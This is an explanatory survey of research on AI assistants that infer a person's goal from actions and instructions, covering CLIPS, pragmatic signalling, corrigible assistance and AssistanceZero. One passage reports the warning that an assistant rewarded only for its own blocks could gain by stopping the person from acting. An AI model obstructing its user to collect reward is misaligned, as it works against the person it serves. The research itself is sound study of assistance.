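*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant that combines evidence from actions and words. CLIPS models the person as planning for both parties. Someone who wants a gem behind two doors works out which key to fetch and which door the assistant should open, then does their own part and expects the assistant to do the rest. CLIPS applies the Boltzmann rule to these joint plans, with a prior over 33 values of beta from 1/8 to 32.

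An instruction is a partial summary of the joint plan. CLIPS scores one as follows:

1. For each possible goal, it takes the joint plan and lists the next actions worth mentioning, such as picking up a key or unlocking a door.
2. It forms every short command that someone could make from that list, with up to three or four actions each.
3. A language model estimates how likely a person would be to express each command in the words actually spoken.
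4. The sum over all the commands, weighted by how likely the person is to choose each one, is the probability of the words under that goal. It enters Bayes' rule just as the probability of a move does.

In the building task, suppose the person has put two blocks beside the first and then says, "Can you put one on top?" Assume the probability of saying this is 0.4 if the person is building a tower or a staircase, and 0.02 if they are building a wall, which has no blocks on top. The actions alone gave the wall a probability of 0.88. The words alone, starting from the original prior, would make the tower most likely, at 0.57. Together, the actions and words give the wall 0.26, the tower 0.06 and the staircase 0.68, so the staircase is now the most likely goal, although neither the actions nor the words alone would make it so.

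### Why the assistant's own moves are not evidence

A joint plan also specifies what the assistant should do. Someone watching from outside could learn about the goal from both players' moves, but the assistant should not treat its own moves as evidence about the goal, because it chose them without knowing what the goal was.

Suppose the assistant has waited for two turns while the person put two blocks beside the first. The person could finish a staircase alone but would want help with a wall or a tower, so the joint plan gives waiting a probability of 0.8 for the staircase and 0.1 for each of the others. If the assistant counts its own two waits as evidence, its belief in a staircase rises from 0.11 to 0.89. It concludes that the person needs no help, so it keeps waiting, and each wait raises the belief further. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this fault in earlier work on cooperative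 inference.

The correction is to leave the assistant's own moves out of the likelihood:

$$P(\theta \mid a^P_{1:t}, \mathrm{do}(a^A_{1:t})) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{k=1}^{t} P(a^P_k \mid s_k, \theta)$$

The *do-operator*, from the mathematics of causation, marks an action as an intervention, which here means the assistant took the action itself. The assistant therefore infers nothing from the action about earlier causes, such as the person's goal, and the belief in the example stays at 0.88, 0.01 and 0.11.

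*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) makes the general argument with a game of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A program learns from recordings of the expert, then has to choose without that knowledge, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice as it would treat the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that one. Treating the choice as an intervention leaves the probability for each box at one half, which is correct.

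An assistant can still learn by acting, even though it doesn't count its own moves as evidence of the person's goal. Ortega and colleagues write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects." If the assistant adds a block and the person removes it, the removal is the person's move, so it counts fully as evidence.

### How much the words added

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles with doors, keys and four gems, and on 25 household tasks in a simulator called VirtualHome. In each, a simulated person took some actions and gave one or more instructions, and CLIPS had to infer the goal and help the person finish. The table compares CLIPS with versions that used only the actions or only the instructions. Plan lengths are relative to those of CLIPS.

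| | Both | Words only | Actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on the true goal, gem puzzles | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Probability on the true goal, household tasks | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Plan length, gem puzzles | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.68 |
| Plan length, household tasks | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.30 |

A hundred people also judged 15 gem puzzles each. On average they gave the true goal a probability of 0.67, and their answers correlated with those of CLIPS at 0.93. An early version of GPT-4 that could read images gave the true goal only 0.29, often because it misread the map.

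The puzzles partly explain the size of the gap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote them to include vague or incomplete instructions, and the actions shown were so uninformative that 0.31 is barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing randomly among four gems.

In the main test, the belief also stayed fixed once the assistant began to help. When the assistant could keep updating it, the actions-only version's plans shortened from 1.68 to 1.15 times the length of the original CLIPS plans in the gem puzzles, and from 1.30 to 1.03 times in the household tasks. Words therefore helped most at the start. An assistant that keeps watching can make up much of the difference later, as long as its early mistakes do little harm.

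Ghose and colleagues' simulated cooking sessions support a similar conclusion. Without a list of recipes, an actions-only version of their robot took an average of 11.75 mistaken steps, and the dialogue-only method of Ma and colleagues took 13.44. The robot that used both actions and stated preferences but asked no questions took 4.90.

However, the robot's first guess was right about as often with both actions and dialogue (57.5%) as with dialogue alone (56.7%). The dialogue method also doesn't look ahead or use the person's past actions when it chooses a step, so some of the gap between the two methods comes from planning rather than better inference. When the robot had the full list of recipes, an actions-only method took almost as few mistaken steps as the combined method (2.12 against 1.92).

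### Acting while several goals are still possible

CLIPS doesn't wait until it is sure. For each action it could take, it works out the expected cost of reaching the goal, weighted by the belief:

$$a^A = \arg\min_{a} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, C_\theta(s, a)$$

Here $C_\theta(s,a)$ is the cost of finishing goal $\theta$ after action $a$. In one puzzle with two red doors, Doors 2 and 3, the person asks the assistant to unlock a red door. Door 2 is the quicker way to the blue gem, the most likely goal, but opening it puts the green gem out of reach, while Door 3 leads to both gems.

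As a made-up example, suppose the probability that the person wants the blue gem is 0.7. Door 2 leads to the blue gem in 8 moves, but choosing it counts as 50 moves if the person wanted green. Door 3 leads to either gem in 10 moves. The expected number of moves is $0.7 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 50 = 20.6$ for Door 2 and 10 for Door 3.

CLIPS opened Door 3. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared it with an assistant that picks one goal at random, weighted by its belief about the goals, and follows the best plan for that goal. That assistant opened Door 2 in 66% of runs.

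An expected-cost calculation is only as good as the belief it uses. CLIPS inferred the wrong goal in only one gem puzzle, because the person had acted inefficiently. In that puzzle, it confidently took the wrong action, while the random rule sometimes helped. The calculation also leaves out the value of what a question might reveal.

### Replacing the planner with a trained model

CLIPS goes through every goal, and many possible commands for each, which becomes too slow as the lists grow. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, move most of this work into training. A small language model watches someone's behaviour and writes down several possible goals $\theta_i$ with probabilities $q_i$. During training, a planner or a second language model scores them:

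$$R = \sum_i q_i \log\big[P(\text{actions} \mid \theta_i)\,P(\theta_i)\big] - \sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

The first sum is higher when the guesses favour goals that are plausible and explain the actions. The second, the *entropy* of the guesses, is higher when the probability is spread over several goals. For a given list of goals, the score is highest when the probabilities match those given by Bayes' rule. After the first "beside" move in the building task, the correct belief of 0.76, 0.06 and 0.17 scores −0.55. Certainty about the wall scores −0.82, and leaving the prior unchanged scores −0.84. Nobody has to label the true goals, because the score depends only on the behaviour and the guesses.

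In a simulated household, an assistant that used the trained model helped a simulated person finish 19.1% faster. With Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2, both run without extended reasoning, the speedups were 17.7% and 9.4%. In a grid world where the person joins two coloured blocks, the trained models gave speedups of 23.0% and 24.5%. The two large models gave none, because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up.

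Much of the benefit came from tracking several possible goals at once. When the model tracked only one guess at a time, the household speedup fell to 10.3%. Without the entropy term, its belief converged on one goal too early, and the speedup was 5.2%.

Zhang and colleagues then had twelve people do four household tasks with an assistant. The speedup was 19.7% with the trained model and 2.6% with the same model before training. Gemini-3-Flash reached 23.4%, but the study was too small to tell whether it was really better than the trained model.

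## When the person acts partly to inform the assistant

The Boltzmann rule usually assumes that people choose a move only for what it does for the task. An assistant that assumes this gives moves a *literal reading*. A *pragmatic reading* allows that the person may have chosen a move partly to inform the assistant. The difference matters most when several moves are equally good. If "beside" and "on top" are equally good moves for someone building a staircase, a literal assistant expects them to pick at random, while a pragmatic assistant expects them to pick whichever looks less like part of a wall or a tower.

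People choose more telling moves when they know that someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing*, first presented in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) had 60 people travel across a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others earned a bonus if a partner who watched their route could work out where the goal was. When the goal was in the upper right corner, going up first was more telling, because going right first also looked like heading for the lower right corner. Those showing the goal took the more telling route an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for the others.

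In a second experiment with 60 people, some coloured tiles were safe and others took points away. People who were showing which colours were safe walked over several of them and went back and forth between them. They returned to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for people who were only doing the task, yet they won as many points. Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to a standard learning algorithm. It learned the tile values better from the people who were showing, even though it assumes nobody is teaching.

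### The limit on what a literal assistant can learn

Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac show in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that this benefit has a limit. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two four-block shapes, and two blocks are already stacked. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

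Suppose the person wants the low shape, and the robot's prior belief in that shape is $b$. The person's only good move is to place a block at the side. However, someone who wanted the tall shape would make the same move half the time. Even if the robot assumes that people never make mistakes, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{low} \mid \text{side}) = \frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b) \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

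With $b$ at 0.2, the belief rises only to 0.33. The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person put a block on top instead, the robot would take that as proof of the tall shape and add the missing block at the side. The person gets the tall shape either way whenever $b$ is below one third, because the ceiling is then below the decision boundary of 0.5.

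Lazarski and Fisac call this the *inference ceiling*. With two possible goals, it appears whenever every best move for the true goal is also a best move for the other. Suppose the true goal has $k$ best moves, the other has $m$, and the assistant's initial belief in the true goal is $b$. After one of the shared moves, that belief cannot exceed $mb/(mb + k(1-b))$. When $k$ and $m$ are equal, it stays at $b$.

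### Four levels of reasoning

The solution is to give the person a reason to choose between the two moves that suit the tall shape. Lazarski and Fisac develop this in four levels. The numbers below again use a prior of 0.2 for the low shape.

1. **A person working alone** ignores the robot. They place a block at the side if they want the low shape, and choose at random between the side and the top if they want the tall one.
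2. **A literal assistant** expects a person of this kind. Its belief in the low shape is 0.33 after a side placement and 0 after a top placement. It usually makes the better move but sometimes slips. If its own beta is 1, it puts the last block at the side 34% of the time after a side placement. After a top placement, it mistakenly adds another block on top 12% of the time.
3. **A person who anticipates the literal assistant** takes these responses into account and chooses the move with the higher expected score.
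4. **A pragmatic assistant** expects a person who reasons in this way, and reads their move accordingly.

The expected scores for the person at the third level are as follows.

| Person's move | Wants the low shape | Wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

The side placement is still best for the low shape, but the tall shape now also has only one best move, which is to put the block on top. This makes the literal assistant certain that the person wants the tall shape, so it rarely makes a mistake. A block at the side would leave it less sure and lead to more mistakes.

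The pragmatic assistant can now treat a side placement as a signal for the low shape, because someone who wanted the tall one would have used the top. If the person reasons perfectly, the assistant's belief in the low shape rises from 0.2 to 1 after one move. The assistant then puts the last block at the side, and the pair earns the full 2 points.

### When one round of reasoning is enough

The levels could continue, with a person who anticipates the pragmatic assistant, an assistant that expects this, and so on. Lazarski and Fisac prove that some games need no further levels. Their theorem has two conditions:

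- Each goal has its own signalling action. A move that is best for one goal at the third level must not be best for any other.
- Signalling costs nothing. After the signal, the pair can still earn as much as if the assistant had known the goal from the start.

If both conditions hold and both players are perfectly rational, the person at the third level and the pragmatic assistant have an optimal pair of strategies for the rest of the game, because the signal makes the assistant certain of the goal and both then act with full knowledge. Neither player can therefore gain by changing strategy.

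Their algorithm, *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response*, checks the conditions. It works out how a literal assistant would respond to each of the person's moves, then finds the person's best moves for each goal. If a move appears under two goals, or if a signal lowers the achievable score, the algorithm stops and reports that the method does not apply. Otherwise it returns a list of signals for each goal. The running time is $O(|\Theta||A^P||A^A|)$, proportional to the number of goals times the number of moves the person has times the number the assistant has. The block game has 8 such combinations, and a game with ten goals and ten moves for each player has 1,000. A planner still has to supply the value of each combination.

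The theorem requires a separate signal for each goal, which rules out the many tasks that have fewer moves than goals. In the building task with a wall, a tower and a staircase, the person has three goals but only two moves, so the theorem doesn't apply. Letting the person wait would give them a third signal, but waiting uses up a turn. Lazarski and Fisac leave games in which several goals share a signal to future work.

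A signal that does nothing for the task can still be worthwhile. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a cooking game in which a person wants either a sandwich or a soup. Both need meat and bread, but only the soup needs tomatoes. In the best joint strategy, the person prepares tomatoes if they want soup and does nothing if they want a sandwich. Doing nothing would be a waste for someone cooking alone, but here the robot infers that the person wants a sandwich, because they would have started on the tomatoes if they wanted soup.

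The players also have to settle on the same code. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, describe a person who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for blue is the obvious code, but pressing blue for red works equally well if both players expect it. Lazarski and Fisac resolve this ambiguity by starting from what a person working alone would do. In the block game, the reverse code would also waste a block, since the low shape has no place for one on top.

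### How much depends on near-perfect reasoning

Lazarski and Fisac tested their method by calculating beliefs in the block game, without human participants. The belief jumps to certainty only if the person never errs. With a prior of 0.2 and an imagined literal assistant whose beta is 1, a side placement raises the pragmatic belief in the low shape to 0.95 if the person's beta is 10, 0.53 if it is 3, and 0.31 if it is 1. The last value is slightly below the literal assistant's ceiling.

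The signal also depends on the imagined literal assistant making occasional mistakes. An assistant that made none would complete the tall shape whatever the person did, so someone who wanted the tall shape would score 2 with either move and again have no reason to prefer the top. Lazarski and Fisac show that the person's incentive to signal shrinks exponentially as the imagined assistant becomes more reliable. If that assistant's beta is 10, the person's beta must exceed about 545 for a side placement to raise the belief in the low shape above one half. The designer can avoid this by choosing a low beta for the imagined assistant, but real people may not imagine an assistant with that beta.

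Fisac and colleagues had earlier found large gains with less perfect simulated people. They simulated a kitchen with four recipes and a person whose beta was 5. When the person signalled and the robot expected signals, they cooked the right meal 97% of the time. When the person ignored what the robot might infer and the robot read every move literally, they succeeded 46% of the time. With a beta of 1, these rates fell to 29% and 24%.

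That comparison changes the person and the robot together, so it can't show which change produced the gain. Malik and colleagues varied them separately in a similar game. When the simulated person signalled without error, literal and pragmatic robots that assumed the person made no errors both made the right recipe every time. When the person didn't signal, the pragmatic robot succeeded 74% of the time and the literal one 70%. Almost all of the gain therefore came from the person's signals rather than the robot's expectation of them.

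This is consistent with the block game, because Malik and colleagues' robot started with equal belief in every recipe. In the block game, the literal and pragmatic readings lead to different moves only when the prior for the low shape is below one third. Above that, a literal assistant that sees a side placement also completes the low shape. Pragmatic reading is most useful when the assistant starts with a strong belief in the wrong goal.

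Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. Participants were told that one was a "student" that expected teaching and the other an "observer" that would only watch. The student robot succeeded more often across all tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). It was clearly better with five possible recipes, but not with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the student robot. Many said they behaved the same way with both robots, and one said she always picked ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes quickly. Ten of the participants had a technical background, which may have made this kind of reasoning easier.

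### When the person is not signalling

An assistant often can't know whether someone is trying to inform it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares the mistake of treating a deliberate signal as an ordinary action with the reverse mistake.

Their example is a robot that watches a person to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, an ordinary walker is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a person who wants to inform the robot always uses the grass. Suppose the robot starts from even odds and sees the person walk on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes an ordinary walker, gives a probability of one third to the grass being allowed. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is trying to inform it, concludes that the grass is forbidden. If the walker just happened to take the pavement, the pragmatic robot is certain of this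 without good evidence.

Milli and Dragan prove that in any game where both players share the payoff, the four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. The person signals and the assistant reads pragmatically.
2. The person signals and the assistant reads literally.
3. The person does not signal and the assistant reads literally.
4. The person does not signal and the assistant reads pragmatically.

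The proof compares each combination with the next. The pragmatic assistant is by definition the best response to a person who signals, so the first combination is at least as good as the second. A person signals only if, with a literal assistant, signalling does at least as well as not signalling, so the second is at least as good as the third. The literal assistant is the best response to a person who doesn't signal, so the third is at least as good as the fourth.

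To illustrate the ranking, the next table shows how often the pair in the block game completes the right shape when the prior for the low shape is 0.2 and neither player slips.

| Assistant | Person | Low shape wanted | Tall shape wanted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Signals | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Literal | Signals | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Literal | Does not signal | 0% | 100% | 80% |
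| Pragmatic | Does not signal | 100% | 50% | 60% |

The last row includes people who want the tall shape but happen to start at the side. The pragmatic assistant interprets starting at the side as a signal for the low shape, so it builds the low shape.

The ranking shows which mismatch is worse, but which assistant is better also depends on how many people signal. In this example, the pragmatic assistant does better overall if more than half of people signal. If the prior for the low shape were 0.05, almost 90% would have to signal, because many more people would want the tall shape and could be misread.

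Milli and Dragan then tested both readings on the data from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot was with people who were trying to teach. More surprisingly, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pragmatic robot with people who were trying to teach, although this difference was not significant.

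Part of the explanation is that only 70.0% of those people fit the teaching model better than the model of someone doing the task. In simulations with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still ahead in these simulations, so people must also have departed from the teaching model in ways that Milli and Dragan could not identify. They also gave the pragmatic robot a blend of the two models, which predicted people's moves much better but did not improve the robot's guesses about the tile values.

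Lazarski and Fisac reply that accuracy is not the only consideration, because a pragmatic assistant responds more to what the person does, even if its model of the person is inaccurate, and so gives the person more control over the result. The block game supports this. With a prior of 0.2, the pair always ends up with the tall shape if the assistant is literal, whereas the person's move decides the shape if the assistant is pragmatic. Lazarski and Fisac call the pragmatic assistant *corrigible*, meaning that the person's next move can overturn its belief, not that it obeys an order to stop.

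This control helps only people who know how the assistant will interpret their actions. Someone who wants the tall shape can get it by starting at the top, but someone who doesn't know this will get the wrong shape half the time. With the literal assistant, knowing the rule doesn't help a person who wants the low shape. The reply is therefore strongest where people work with the same assistant repeatedly and can learn its habits. Milli and Dragan's data can't test this, because the robots in their analysis learned from finished demonstrations, so nobody could react to a wrong guess.

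### Learning how a particular person communicates

An assistant can keep a joint belief about the person's goal and whether they are signalling, instead of committing to one reading. In the block game, suppose the assistant puts a 70% chance on the person signalling. Someone who wants the tall shape would then start at the side only 15% of the time, so a side placement raises the assistant's belief in the low shape from 0.2 to 0.63. If the chance of signalling were 30%, the belief would rise only to 0.42, and the assistant would still build the tall shape. In *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), a robot learned a person's reward more accurately when it also kept a distribution over their teaching strategies.

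An assistant may not be able to tell from a single move whether the person meant it as a signal. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, found that people recognise a movement as communication when it is repetitive and unlikely to serve any outside purpose. Walking back and forth over safe tiles fits that description, but placing a block at the side of a half-built shape doesn't. The block is part of the shape, so signalling with it takes no extra moves, but this also means it looks the same whether or not the person intends a signal.

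Over repeated rounds, feedback can reveal a person's habits. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) covers this with spoken-style instructions instead of moves. Two simulated speakers told a builder which blocks to stack and sometimes left out the colour or the number. Filling the gap by copying the previous stack always worked with one speaker, but gave the wrong structure in 8 of 12 cases with the other.

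Human builders became less confident about the second, unreliable speaker's incomplete instructions but continued to trust the complete ones. Of three language models, GPT-5.1 came closest to this pattern, with ratings 0.6 points lower for the second speaker on a four-point scale, compared with 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. Despite these lower ratings, none of the models asked the unreliable speaker many more questions than the reliable one when they could pay for clarification.

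An assistant can also create situations in which even a person's ordinary actions help reveal their goal. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), a robot looks ahead for points where people with different goals would act differently next, and steers the task towards them while still making progress. In a cooking task with up to 30 possible meals, the robot identified the right meal earlier than methods without this steering. The person doesn't need to know a signalling code, but the robot still needs a complete list of goals and a good model of how people pursue each one.

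## Training an assistant when the goals are too many to list

No computer can consider every house a person might want to build, the way a robot can consider each of thirty recipes. Laidlaw and colleagues studied this problem with the *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, in which an assistant tries to help a principal build a house from a plan the assistant can't see. The game has about $10^{400}$ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

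The two players share an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and each of its 1,100 locations holds one of ten block types, including air. On every turn a player can do nothing, move, place a block or break one. That makes more than 20,000 actions, although a player can reach only nearby blocks. The plans come from an existing collection of houses that people built in Minecraft, and the assistant never sees the test houses during training.

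Both players earn 1 point when either of them places or breaks a block correctly, and both lose 1 point when either does so wrongly. If a block is right with probability $p$, the expected reward for placing it is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which is positive only when $p$ is above one half. In the small building task, where the assistant starts with 0.5 on a wall, 0.3 on a tower and 0.2 on a staircase, a block beside the first has an expected reward of 0.4 and a block on top has an expected reward of 0. Mistakes do fairly little harm in this game because breaking a wrong block earns the lost point back, so the pair mainly loses time.

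Some kinds of help, such as digging the foundation, need little knowledge of the plan. Adding the final decorations requires much more specific information.

### Why ordinary reinforcement learning does almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly by trial and error, without planning ahead. The assistant practised with a simulated person controlled by a fixed human model. After each stretch of play, PPO made the better-rewarded actions more likely.

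The reward is a very noisy training signal. It includes points for the person's moves, which the assistant hardly controls. A sensible guess about a block can still be wrong, and the consequences of a move may appear hundreds of turns later. An untrained assistant places and breaks blocks almost at random, which usually loses points, while doing nothing loses none. That is the clearest pattern early in training, so PPO settles on building little or nothing before the assistant has learned enough about houses to guess well.

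The table gives results for 1,000 test houses with the same simulated person. Human actions are the blocks that the person places or breaks.

| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory of earlier moves | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own blocks | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
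| The same, with extra training on block types | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero, the method that Laidlaw and colleagues developed instead, saved the person 42 of 200 actions (21%) and increased the share of the house completed. Both measures are needed because an assistant could also reduce the person's actions by getting in the way until they stopped building.

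Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks made the signal less noisy, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could gain by keeping the person from acting so that it can place the blocks itself. They also trained PPO to predict the house as an extra task, which lowered the assistant's share from 7.2% to 2.8% when added to the best version. In another version, which also lacked PPO's usual incentive to keep trying varied actions, the assistant did so much damage that the pair completed only 62.4% of the house, less than the person completed alone.

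### How AssistanceZero predicts and plans

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding how to act on it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with *Monte Carlo tree search*. The search simulates sequences of moves and mostly explores the promising ones. AlphaZero can use the rules of chess to simulate moves and determine who has won, but an assistant has to predict both what the person will do next and which blocks will earn points.

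A single network takes in the history of the game and produces four outputs:

- **Policy:** how promising each of the assistant's possible actions looks.
- **Value:** how much reward the pair can expect from here on.
- **Goal:** for each location, the probability that each of the ten block types belongs there.
- **Next human action:** how likely the person is to take each possible action.

The goal output makes the huge goal set manageable by using 11,000 probabilities, ten for each location, instead of one for each of $10^{400}$ houses. These are enough to calculate the expected reward of a block, which depends only on what belongs in that location. On their own, they can't represent a belief such as "the walls are either all stone or all wood". But the network makes a new prediction after every move, so a single wooden block can change its predictions for the whole wall.

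To choose an action, AssistanceZero repeats these steps:

1. Starting from the current history $h$, the search picks the assistant action with the highest score, according to the formula below.
2. It draws a reply for the person from the predicted human actions.
3. It works out the new arrangement of blocks and uses the goal prediction to estimate the reward.
4. It continues in the same way until it reaches a situation it hasn't examined before. There it runs the network again, and passes the value estimate and the rewards along the way back to the earlier actions.

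The score in step 1 is

$$Q(h,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h,b)}}{1 + N(h,a)}$$

Here $Q(h,a)$ is the average result of action $a$ in the simulations so far, $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the policy output, and $N(h,a)$ counts how often the search has tried $a$. The second term, weighted by the constant $c$, is large for actions that the policy rates highly but the search has rarely tried. After 100 simulations in training, or 20 in the tests, the assistant favours the action that the search tried most often.

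The small building task shows why a search that looks ahead might hold a block back. Suppose beta is 1 and placing a block either on top of the first one or beside it is always right for a staircase. At the start, a block on top is worth 0. If the person then places a block on top, the beliefs shift and another block there becomes worth 0.72. If the person places a block beside the first one, a block on top becomes worth −0.53. Waiting for the person's move and then placing the block only in the first case is worth 0.30 on average, compared with 0 for placing it immediately.

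The estimate in step 3 treats the two players differently:

$$\hat R = \sum_\theta R^P(s, a^P; \theta)\,\hat p(\theta \mid h') + \sum_\theta R^A(s, a^A; \theta)\,\hat p(\theta \mid h)$$

$R^P$ and $R^A$ are the points from the person's block and the assistant's block. The prediction for the person's block uses $h'$, the history after both have moved, because the person's choice reveals something about the plan. The prediction for the assistant's block uses $h$, the history before the move, because, as in CLIPS, the assistant's own moves are not evidence about the plan. This also makes the estimates less noisy.

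Training alternates between playing many games at once with the simulated person and updating the network on the recordings. The policy output learns to match the search's choices, and the value output learns to predict the rewards that followed. The goal output learns from the actual plan, which the simulation can reveal afterwards, and the human-action output learns from what the simulated person did. A fifth part of the training objective keeps the goal predictions from drifting too far towards the most recent houses. Without it, the share of the house that the assistant built fell from 25.2% to 18.1% in a smaller test. Without memory of earlier moves, the share fell to about zero, since those moves hold most of the evidence about the plan.

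The search was useful mainly for training the policy. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched it off after training and let the assistant follow the policy output alone, the assistant's share was 27.3%, no worse than before. The advantage over PPO therefore doesn't come from extra computation during play.

### Choosing the simulated person

AssistanceZero needs about eight million turns of practice, far more than volunteers could provide, so it practices with a simulated person. The quality of the assistant therefore depends on how that person is simulated. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models for simulating the person, of three kinds.

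The first kind of model maximises reward. One such model used PPO with some added randomness, which approximates the Boltzmann rule, and the other used AlphaZero. The second kind imitates people. Five people built houses in 18 recorded sessions, nine alone and nine with an experienced player as the assistant. Three networks then learned to predict the person's next action from the plan and the blocks placed so far. One was trained on the solo sessions, one on the assisted sessions and one on both.

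The third kind, called *piKL*, combines imitation with search. It uses the score from step 1, but takes $\pi$ from the imitation model and the rewards from the real plan, which a simulated person can see. The larger $c$ is, the more closely the model follows what people did instead of choosing actions that earn more points.

The next table compares four of the models with real people. Prediction error is the *cross-entropy*, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the action a person took. The last two columns show how much of a house each completed alone.

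| Human model | Prediction error | Built after 5 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward-maximising (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation, all sessions | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

With natural logarithms, an error of 1.89 means the person's actual action typically had a probability of about 15%. Spreading the probability evenly over 20,000 actions would give an error of 9.9, so the PPO model predicted people's actions worse than an even spread would. It often gave high probability to actions people didn't take, and it built far too fast.

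The imitation model predicted single actions best but built too slowly. Its small errors add up and lead to half-built houses unlike any in the recordings, where it can no longer reliably predict what a person would do. Adding search gets it out of such situations but makes its predictions slightly worse. The parameter $c$ sets the balance between imitation and search. With $c$ at 10, piKL completed 60% of a house in five minutes, well ahead of people, and with $c$ at 50 it completed only 36%. Laidlaw and colleagues set $c$ to 30.

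Neither score measures which human model trains the best assistant. An assistant can do well with one simulated person by relying on habits that real people don't share, and testing it with the same simulated person would not reveal this. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained one assistant with each of the eight human models and tested every assistant with all eight. Most pairs completed at least as much of the house as the simulated person did alone, and the simulated person took fewer actions. The assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst. This is a reason for caution about any method that assumes people act near-optimally, although the assistants were tested with programs rather than real people.

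The chosen model, piKL trained on all sessions, plans as if the assistant will do nothing. Whether a move would inform the assistant therefore has no effect on the model's choice, except where the imitation part has copied informative moves from people who had a human helper.

### Building with real people

Sixteen people then built houses with the finished assistant. Each had a different test house, which they saw as a transparent blueprint in the game. They built it once for practice and then four more times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an experienced human player, and with an assistant trained by imitation. The order varied between participants because people get faster at a house they have built before. Nobody told them which assistant they had, and none of the assistants, including the human player, could see the blueprint.

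Laidlaw and colleagues built the imitation-trained assistant in much the same way that companies train language models. The network first learned to predict a simulated builder's moves without seeing the builder's plan. It then learned to imitate the expert helper in the recorded sessions.

| Assistant | Helpfulness out of 5, rated by participants |
|---|---|
| Imitation-trained | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
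| Human expert | 4.0 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. In simulation, AssistanceZero reduced the chosen human model's actions from 245 to 179, while the imitation-trained assistant reduced them only to 241.

Participants were most impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections, such as when it had built walls too tall. It had no programmed rule about wall heights, but its network had been trained on many houses, and removing a single block was enough to change its prediction for the whole top row.

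The gap between 1.7 and 3.1 overstates what the assistance game contributes, because the imitation-trained assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings to get the most out of those sessions, but tuning doesn't replace more examples. They also left out training on human ratings, the usual next step for chatbots, because a single action, such as one step to the left, is hard to rate.

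The study also tested a favorable case, in which the blueprint kept each participant's goal fixed and every test house came from the same collection as the training houses. A network that has seen only houses may give a ship very little probability, even though the goal output can in principle represent any arrangement of blocks. That would bring back the problem of the missing arch in a form that is harder to notice.

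### The same problem with chat assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the approach could also train language models. The messages in a chat would be the actions, a description of what the user wants would be the hidden goal, and a second language model would play the user, possibly after training on real chats.

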